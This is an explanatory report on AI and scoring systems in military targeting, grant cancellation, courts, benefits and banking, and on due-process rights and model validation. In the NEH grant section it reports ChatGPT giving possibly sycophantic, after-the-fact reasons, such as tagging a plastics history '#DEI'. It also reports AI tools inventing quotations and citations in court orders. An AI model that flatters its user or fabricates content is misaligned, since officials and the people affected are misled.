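Software that proposes targets could plausibly help check them too. It can compare new satellite images with old ones and search maps for schools and hospitals, and it can do this for every target without fatigue. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake that analysts made in Minab. Some targeting specialists want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person investigating any mismatch.

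Nobody has published good evidence that military AI has reduced harm. The closest thing to a test is in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars' figures for the two years before and after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
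| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, so the figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer. They also do not show that Maven caused the rise, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017 and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

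Finding more objects also does not mean finding the right ones. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two of the three men inside. Shabibi reports that the survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. On the survivor's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established that the people in it were a threat.

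Claims about civilian deaths per strike and total civilian deaths need separate tests, because a system might reduce deaths per strike and still increase the total. Suppose it cuts civilian deaths per strike from 0.4 to 0.2, but its speed lets commanders carry out 300 strikes instead of 100. Total civilian deaths would rise from 40 to 60.

To test both claims, researchers would need a record of every strike showing whether AI had proposed or checked the target, how old the intelligence was, how long people spent reviewing it and which rules applied. They would also need counts of civilian casualties from investigators outside the military. The Pentagon already reports to Congress on alleged civilian harm. In its latest report, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two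 strikes* (2026). Such reports would be much more useful if they included the details about AI and review.

Strike records would miss one of the main possible benefits, the attacks that never happen because a check removes a school from the target list. Researchers should therefore also count rejected targets and establish whether the rejections were correct. The military could also test the software without carrying out strikes. It could take a list of sites whose current use it has confirmed, insert some outdated classifications, and randomly assign teams to review the list with or without Maven. Counting the errors each team caught, under both normal and wartime deadlines, would show whether Maven helps and how much of the benefit remains when people have to hurry.

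## Language models that read files and draft decisions

Maven uses language models to summarise intelligence reports, and courts and civilian agencies have begun to use similar models on their own files. Older systems need structured data, such as the nine recorded facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses. A language model can take a grant application, an interview transcript or a set of court papers as it stands, along with a written instruction called a prompt, and write a classification, a summary or a draft decision with reasons.

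The prompt acts as the rule, setting out what to look for and how strong the signs must be. Anyone can write one in a minute. A statistician building a risk score needs past cases with known outcomes, which encourages testing because some of those cases can be used to measure how often the score is wrong. Writing a prompt requires no such cases, so an institution can apply one to thousands of files without ever learning its error rate.

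The reasons a language model gives also need care. The model produces text in small pieces, each depending on the text before it. If a prompt asks for a yes or no and then an explanation, the explanation depends on the answer and cannot have led to it. Many newer models write out their working before they answer, which tends to improve accuracy, but the working may still leave out something that affected the result. Changing one fact in the file and running the prompt again is often a better way to find out what mattered than reading the explanation.

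### One question about more than 1,000 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon, who heard the resulting lawsuits, described what happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

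President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated existing grants as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI or related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He did not search for "white" or "heterosexual", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

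Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. He pasted in each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and add a factual explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT would interpret the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

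| Project | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | Yes | The industry influenced officials and affected waste management. The answer ended with "#DEI" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Yes | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising old recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
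| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in 1873 | Yes | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises Chinese American veterans |
| Discussions of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

The words "at all" set a very low threshold. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 grants, 100 exist mainly to promote DEI and another 500 touch on race, religion, women or public access. A model that answered Fox's question perfectly would flag all 600, though only one in six mainly promotes DEI. A more capable model would still flag the other 500, because the prompt's wording covers them.

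The answer about plastics makes little sense on any reading, so the wording does not explain it. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons because the requests implied that Fox wanted them. Language models have a known tendency to agree with their users, but ChatGPT also answered no to some projects. The evidence does not show how much of the problem came from this tendency.

The last two rows of the table come close to a test that changes only one fact. Both projects brought people together to discuss veterans and war, and the clearest difference was that one concerned Chinese Americans. McMahon treated the different answers as evidence of racial discrimination.

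### Who cancelled the grants?

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants for cancellation, alongside the staff ratings. The court's figures suggest that the answers played a smaller role than *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes, which treats them as the basis for cancelling all of the grants. The officials cancelled 1,057 grants because ChatGPT or the staff ratings had linked them to DEI. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, so some 420 lost their funding without a DEI label. Only about 40 grants from President Biden's term survived, which means that roughly nine in ten grants without the label were also cancelled. ChatGPT probably gave the officials a reason for many cancellations they would have made anyway.

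By law, decisions about NEH grants belonged to its acting chair, Michael McDonald. He objected to cancelling projects that had no real connection to DEI, but wrote to Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". In practice, Fox and his DOGE colleague Cavanaugh made the decisions. They rejected McDonald's advice, and he did not know that they had used ChatGPT. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent the letters from an outside email account.

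In court, the government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight the context of each grant, and denied that the cancellations relied on race or other protected characteristics. McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" and its classifications were the government's own. Fox called the answers an intermediate step, but nobody could point to a case in which he had read a reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

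The court found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. It ordered the government to withdraw the letters, but not to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal court could uphold the result solely because DOGE lacked the power to cancel grants, which would leave open who is responsible for AI output.

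Ascher notes that courts rarely see such direct evidence of discrimination. Officials seldom write down that they oppose a project because it concerns Black history, but ChatGPT's answers repeatedly gave that reason. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. Details of the prompt and answers emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

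### Draft orders in two federal courts

In 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

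Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the court file. An early draft then went onto the public record without the usual review by several lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In Neals's court, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for a securities case. Neals blamed human error for the draft's release, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

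Both courts skipped their existing review process, which might have caught the mistakes. One possible reason is that a language model's first draft reads like a finished order, so colleagues may not realise that somebody still has to check it, as they would with a clerk's rough notes.

The parties to the cases found the errors because they knew the facts and had a strong reason to read closely. Someone who applies for a benefit without a lawyer is less likely to notice that a decision letter cites the wrong rule. Particle News' *Federal judges admit staff used AI in error filled orders* reports that Wingate now requires a second independent review and printed copies of every cited case, while Neals has banned AI use in writing. Printed cases should expose an invented precedent, but a reviewer must check the court file to find a false statement about a defendant. A ban also depends on people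 obeying it, and Neals said the intern had already broken the court's policy.

### How many judges use AI?

The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University survey. The team emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges it had identified, and 112 replied. Of these, 22.4% used AI in their work weekly or daily, 38.4% had never used it, and the rest used it less often. Judges preferred tools built for legal work to general chatbots. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%).

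If the judges who replied were typical, the margin of error on the share who had used AI would be about nine percentage points. The 390 judges who did not reply create more uncertainty. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of them had used AI, to about 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who use AI may have been keener to answer, or more reluctant to admit it. The survey also ran in December 2025, less than two months after the Senate committee published the letters from Wingate and Neals. Only six appeal court judges replied, too few to describe that group.

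About a third of judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Almost half said the courts had not offered them any training.

### Models in the judge's role

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a fictional war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favoured. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges more than precedent did, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges failed.

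In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same researchers tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law applied to a road accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. This is strong evidence that newer models can apply a stated rule to stated facts more consistently than judges. But some judges may have knowingly departed from the rule because they thought its result was unfair, as Virginia's judges did when risk scores recommended jail for young offenders. The experiments also supplied the facts, whereas in many real trials the court must decide which witness to believe.

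Courts often ask whether somebody behaved reasonably. No formula settles this, and the answer depends partly on what ordinary people think. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 language models with people on 25 such questions in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* and found that the models' answers generally tracked people's.

Even if a model matches majority opinion on every question, that does not show that a panel of chatbots could replace a jury. If 60% of the public think a delay was reasonable, the chance that 12 jurors drawn at random all start on the same side is about 0.2%. Twelve copies of a model that always gives the majority view would agree at once, without discussing the minority's reasons.

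A language model might also favour whichever side argues better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by having some models write arguments and 20 model configurations act as judges, all with identical prompts. Before buying a system, an agency could run a similar test, keeping the facts of each case the same, varying the quality of the arguments and counting how often the decision changed.

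*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's procurement appeals board and found invented content, wrong citations and weak arguments. These results were a fair reason not to use those models as judges, but they can be a poor guide to later models, which need their own tests.

### What officials gain

Experiments on models working alone do not show whether officials do better with a model's help. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the closest controlled trials, which randomly varied whether law students had AI help with six legal tasks. Both tools tested made students considerably more productive on most tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview also led to more invented material in their work, whereas Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it writes, did not. This gives some support to the judges who prefer specialist legal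 tools.

Government agencies have mostly measured how much time these tools save. In a 2025 evaluation, the UK Home Office found that a tool for summarising asylum interviews saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case. The Home Office had excluded 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. In a larger British trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them 26 minutes a day, but the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence in its own evaluation that such savings made staff more productive.

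At the Home Office's rates, 100 summaries would save about 38 hours and include nine faulty ones. If a caseworker needed another 23 minutes to check each summary against the transcript, the saving would disappear. Checking ten at random would take less than four hours and give a rough idea of the error rate, but it would probably miss eight of the nine faulty summaries, and a missing detail could affect an asylum seeker's whole claim.

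Ascher suggests that agencies should use language models only where officials can properly check the output. A clerk can look up a cited case in a minute or two, but has to read the whole file to find out what a summary left out. The humanities grants were easy to check because each answer was a single sentence about a short description. At a minute each, one person could have read all 1,057 in about 18 hours.

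## The right to reasons, review and appeal

The scholars and museums that lost humanities grants learned how ChatGPT had classified their projects only because they sued and a judge ordered a fuller search for documents. Most people affected by a computational system never obtain documents through a court. What they can demand without suing depends on where they live, what they stand to lose and how much of the decision a person made.

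### Notice, a record and a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. An agency that wants to stop a benefit must usually tell the recipient why and offer a hearing. Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation weakens both protections.

Citron gives an example from Colorado, where programmers changed more than 900 benefit rules while coding them. A woman of 60 loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the computer does not classify her that way. The caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, the programmers may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives, or the result may depend on whether she is a "beggar", a question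 that no federal or state policy requires. The system keeps no record of its steps, so neither she nor a hearing officer can tell which explanation is right.

Citron's first remedy is an audit trail that records the facts and rules the computer applied at each step. The agency would use this record to write the notice. She also recommends that agencies train hearing officers to expect computer errors and require them to explain in writing how far they relied on the computer's output.

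Citron also wanted courts to change how they decide what a hearing must include. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a benefit system's code and finds a fault that takes $600 a year from each of 2,000 people. A court that considers only one claimant compares $50,000 with $600 and refuses to pay for the expert. But correcting the fault is worth $1.2 million a year to all 2,000 claimants. The expert might find nothing, but the expected benefit in the first year would exceed the fee if the chance of finding such a fault were above about 4%.

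### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk score whose unequal error rates caused a dispute in Florida, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings when ruling out probation. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not test the score's accuracy, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret.

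The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence. He had seen his COMPAS score, could argue against it, and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record. The court also found that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight". This finding relied on the judge's statement, made after Loomis challenged the sentence, that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

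The court barred judges in future cases from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing a score must warn that the scoring method is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest racial disparities, and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population.

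Even with these protections, Loomis could confirm that the report listed the right number of arrests but could not tell whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The judges could not tell either, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to let Northpointe file a brief, over one justice's objection. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

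### Teacher ratings in Houston

Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a commercial system that compares the progress of a teacher's students with the state average. It divides the teacher's estimated effect by the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A teacher whose result is below −2 gets the lowest of five ratings. If the standard error is 2 points, a teacher with an estimated effect of −4.02 has a result of −2.01 and gets the lowest rating, while a teacher with an estimated effect of −3.98 has a result of −1.99 and gets the second-lowest. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

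The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014, according to Education Week (2017). SAS, the maker of EVAAS, would not show its formula to the teachers or even to the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than a teacher would. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compares the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after a drug test. An appeal court overturned those dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested.

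The judge let the claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure to use. Because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", the teachers had no right to a better method, though they might have a right to check their scores. The district settled later that year. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

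### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. An assessor records each person's needs, and a formula converts them into dollars. For one plaintiff, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for age, added $8,881.87 for living arrangements and then made further adjustments. In 2011 the state cut budgets, by as much as 42% according to the complaint published by Courthouse News Service. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* that the judge found that the state, in a later version of its notice, still told people only that several factors "may have affected" their budget.

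The lawsuit also revealed how the state had built the formula. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), staff began with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and used only 733 after further losses. The state itself estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little. It defended the formula by saying that the sample was large enough and that people on average spent less than their budgets, but that average does not help the people whose budgets are too small.

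Staff had once reviewed budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they looked at, though that figure may exaggerate how often the formula was wrong overall, as with the fraud appeals in Michigan. The state then abolished these reviews. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget. The judge ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

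### Why the rulings differ

| | Loomis | Houston teachers | Idaho care budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the output | One factor among several, by the judge's account | Up to half of a teacher's appraisal, and a ground for dismissal | A fixed limit on spending |
| What the person could check | The answers about their record | Too little to verify the score | The formula and its data, after suing |
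| Power to correct the result | The judge could ignore the score | A hearing officer could, in theory | A hearing officer could not |
| Ruling | Sentence upheld, with limits and warnings | Claim could go to trial | Process violated due process |

Both makers kept their formulas secret, and the Wisconsin and Houston cases differed mainly in how much the decision depended on the score. This gives agencies a reason to describe any system as mere advice. Houston's school district tried this, calling the score one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score the district used to decide whom to remove. In effect, the judge looked at how much the score counted in practice, while Wisconsin's court accepted a judge's own account of how little it had mattered.

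The rulings have limited reach. Loomis binds only Wisconsin's courts. The other two rulings came from federal trial courts, although an appeal court had upheld the Idaho judge's earlier order on notices.

### What European law requires

US due process restricts only public bodies, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

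The word "solely" left a gap that the SCHUFA case exposed. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely someone is to repay. An applicant who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general explanation. It said the bank had made the decision, but the bank did not know the formula. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

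In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used their data. An explanation might be sufficient if it showed how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed without an unpaid bill from March. Providing only a complex formula would not be sufficient.

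That kind of explanation can help someone find a wrong entry or improve their chances next time, but it does not show whether the system predicts the right thing. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) notes that research on how people can reverse such decisions usually begins after someone has chosen what the system will predict. A patient whom the US health algorithm passed over could have been told, accurately, that their medical costs were too low, without learning that cost was a poor measure of need.

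Britain kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions automatically on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, without having to fit one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A lender can therefore refuse a loan by computer without the applicant's consent, but must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene.

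The British rules apply when no human has had "meaningful" involvement, so an institution should not be able to avoid them by having a clerk approve every result unread. Most of the safeguards help only people who object, and silence can be taken for agreement, as it is with German payment orders. Supporters of the change can argue that the old exceptions were hard to apply and that the safeguards matter more than a ban.

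### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses a computational system to sort applications for visitor visas by complexity. On paper, its safeguards are better than most. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Officers do not see the system's analysis. The department chose a decision tree over more complex methods because it is easier to explain. It also published an impact assessment, which a government directive requires, and an outside review by the National Research Council.

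*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and the published assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses. Many of the supporting documents are not public.

Applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's cases. One post described a traveller who had C$1,500 for a four-hour stop in Canada and was refused for insufficient funds. Others wrote about waits that had grown from about 210 days to more than 390, and a pregnant woman feared that her parents would not get visas before the birth. The assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as little or none, which takes little account of the harm a delay can cause.

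This is weak evidence about the triage system. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative, and only about 5% of their collection dealt specifically with visitor visas. Officers made the refusals, and slow processing has many possible causes. The study does show that applicants can be left not knowing why they were refused even when the model is easy for its owner to explain. Fast approval of simple applications also helps the people who needed help least, unless officers use the time saved on the other applications.

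### Trade secrets

Companies argue that they invest in their formulas and would lose the benefit if competitors could copy them. They also argue that people who know a formula can manipulate it. The second argument is strongest for fraud and security checks, and Citron would exempt the US no-fly list from a general rule that agencies publish their code.

Houston's school district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said this did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. The district could stop using the secret score for dismissals. Teachers have no say in which system the district uses, whereas a company can choose between keeping its methods secret and having public customers.

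Idaho considered a new assessment tool whose publisher barred benefit recipients from reading the manual, and asked a federal court for permission to enforce the ban. A judge refused in 2023 because keeping the manual from people even during appeals "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023). Idaho could then release the manual or find another tool. Twenty other states and the District of Columbia already used the tool, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023).

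In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see. This keeps the secret from competitors, but it works only if the regulator has the time and skill to examine the formula.

Without disclosure, an agency may drop a formula and return to human judgement that is just as hard to inspect. Courts do not usually ask whether the replacement makes fewer mistakes.

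### Why appeals seldom correct the system

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a year and 1,000 are wrong. If 50 of the people who received wrong decisions appeal and 40 win, the agency corrects 40 errors and leaves 960 in place. The same system then produces another 1,000 errors the next year. If staff studied the 40 successful appeals and found that one faulty rule had caused half of all the errors, fixing that rule would prevent 500 a year.

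Agencies often have little reason to look for errors. Australia's government could lose individual Robodebt appeals and continue the scheme. Houston's school district told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's rating. Appeals also mainly reveal errors that hurt the person affected, since people rarely appeal against an overpayment or a visa granted by mistake.

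Group lawsuits can challenge the system itself. In Idaho, 16 people sued on behalf of about 3,600, and the judge awarded their lawyers $400,234 for part of the first four years' work. The award was more than most people who need such care could pay, but it came to about $111 for each person in the group.

Even a group that wins its case may wait years for a better system, because building a good formula takes much longer than ordering an agency to stop using a bad one. Idaho's settlement promised clearer notices, a written standard for larger budgets and access to the assessment's scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. But the state had still not introduced a fair replacement for the formula when the court appointed an expert to speed up the work in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

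With an audit trail of the kind Citron proposed, an agency could respond to one successful appeal by finding every other file in which the computer had applied the same faulty rule, without waiting for a group lawsuit.

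## Testing, public registers and contracts with suppliers

An appeal can correct an error only after someone has been harmed and objects. Other rules require institutions to test their systems, publish which ones they use, or keep some control over their suppliers. Many governments have adopted such rules, but few have measured whether they work. The best evidence comes from banking.

### How banks check their models

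After the mortgage crash, the US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, addressed the risk of relying on a faulty model or misusing a sound one. It asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those recently retired. Staff who had not built a model and had no stake in it were to validate it, even if the bank had bought it from a supplier. They would examine its design, compare its predictions with outcomes, and watch for changes in customers or markets that might make it unreliable. The bank was to review every model at least once a year.

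The main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The rating-agency staff who privately found that mortgage securities were far more closely linked than the ratings assumed had the competence, but they were not responsible for those ratings.

Supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the main steps of validation, but drops the yearly review. It says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text puts less emphasis on keeping validators separate from developers. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks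 with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion. One reason for the change was that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks.

The new definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules, so the guidance would probably not cover a bank's use of a calculation like Robodebt's income averaging. The guidance also excludes AI agents and language models that generate text, because supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing.

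The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners that creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners are to consider how much harm a system could do and how freely it can act, rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators have also been asking banks how they would shut down an AI agent. Knight Capital had no good way to shut down its trading software when it malfunctioned in 2012.

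### Does outside testing change anything?

Large European banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The riskier the loans, the more capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, so a model that underestimates risk saves the bank money.

Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) checked the internal models of 65 banks in 200 on-site investigations. According to the ECB's *ECB’s large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks’ internal models* (2021), inspectors reported more than 5,000 problems and set binding deadlines for fixing them. The banks had to raise their risk-weighted assets (their loans and investments, adjusted for risk) by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models investigated. On average, their main capital ratio fell by about 0.7 percentage points.

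These banks already had their own validation staff, so the review suggests that outsiders with the power to order changes can achieve what internal checks do not. But the higher figures reflect the supervisor's judgement and do not prove that the corrected models predicted losses better.

Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, studied 267 inspections after which supervisors made banks count their loans as riskier. The extra capital the banks then had to hold depended almost entirely on how severe the problems were rather than how many there were, and the severe ones mostly concerned poor handling of data. An institution that reports how many faults its auditors found therefore reveals little about whether its systems are safe.

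Incentives help explain why banks had not found the faults themselves. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that German banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 50 to 100 unexpected defaults for every 10,000 loans. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, found that existing penalties gave banks only weak reasons to improve their models.

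There is less evidence about the US guidance, SR 11-7. Orrick reports that banks spent heavily to comply with it, but this does not show that their models improved.

### Testing a tool with the people who use it

Validation can show whether a score predicts well, but not whether officials make better decisions with it. A randomised trial can test this, as in Dane County, where the judge saw the PSA risk score only in even-numbered cases.

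That design assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect how the judge decides another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this assumption is doubtful and model three ways it could fail.

Judges like to be consistent, so they may ignore a tool's recommendations if they see them in only some cases. If a judge would follow recommendations only when they appear in more than 60% of cases, a trial that provides them in half of cases would show almost no effect, even though the judge would follow every one after a full rollout.

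Limited capacity can make a trial too optimistic instead. A court might be able to supervise ten high-risk defendants a week when the tool would flag 16. If the judge sees only half of the cases with the tool during the trial, it flags about eight defendants, and the judge can act on every flag. After a full rollout, the judge can act on only ten of the 16.

A judge who learns that several flags were wrong may stop trusting the rest and ignore even the correct ones. The numbers of flags and errors both depend on the threshold for flagging, so an agency that changes the threshold after a trial can no longer rely on the trial's result.

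Economists deal with similar problems by randomising twice. A court system could randomly assign judges to see the tool in none, half or all of their cases, then choose the cases at random for the judges who see it in half. Comparing the groups would show whether judges respond differently when they see the tool in every case. Raji and Liu note that researchers have rarely used this design to study how people work with algorithms.

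The design needs many judges, which Dane County's trial did not have. One judge's cases tend to resemble each other, so they give less information about differences between judges than the same number of unrelated cases. If each judge decides *m* cases and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective number of cases shrinks by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 20 judges, 100 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so 2,000 cases give about as much information as 336 independent ones. A single county can rarely run such a trial, but a state or a national agency could introduce a tool in its offices in random order at little extra cost. The models show that a trial with one judge cannot rule out these kinds of behaviour, but they do not show that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways.

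### Impact assessments and legal duties

Canada requires federal agencies to assess an automated decision system before they use it. As Das and colleagues describe, officials answer a questionnaire about matters such as the system's effect on rights, its use of personal data and the ways people can challenge a decision. Their answers produce a score that determines which of four impact levels the system falls under. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.

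The agency scores its own system, and a low score means less work for the agency. A similar incentive led banks to underestimate risk. An outside reviewer who could raise the impact level would bring the process closer to effective challenge.

The EU's AI Act also covers companies. It treats systems as high-risk if they help decide matters such as employment, credit, education or migration. According to the business federation FEDIL, the duties for these systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Most developers of such systems can assess their own compliance, although biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Green's doubts about whether people can oversee algorithms also apply to the Act's oversight duty.

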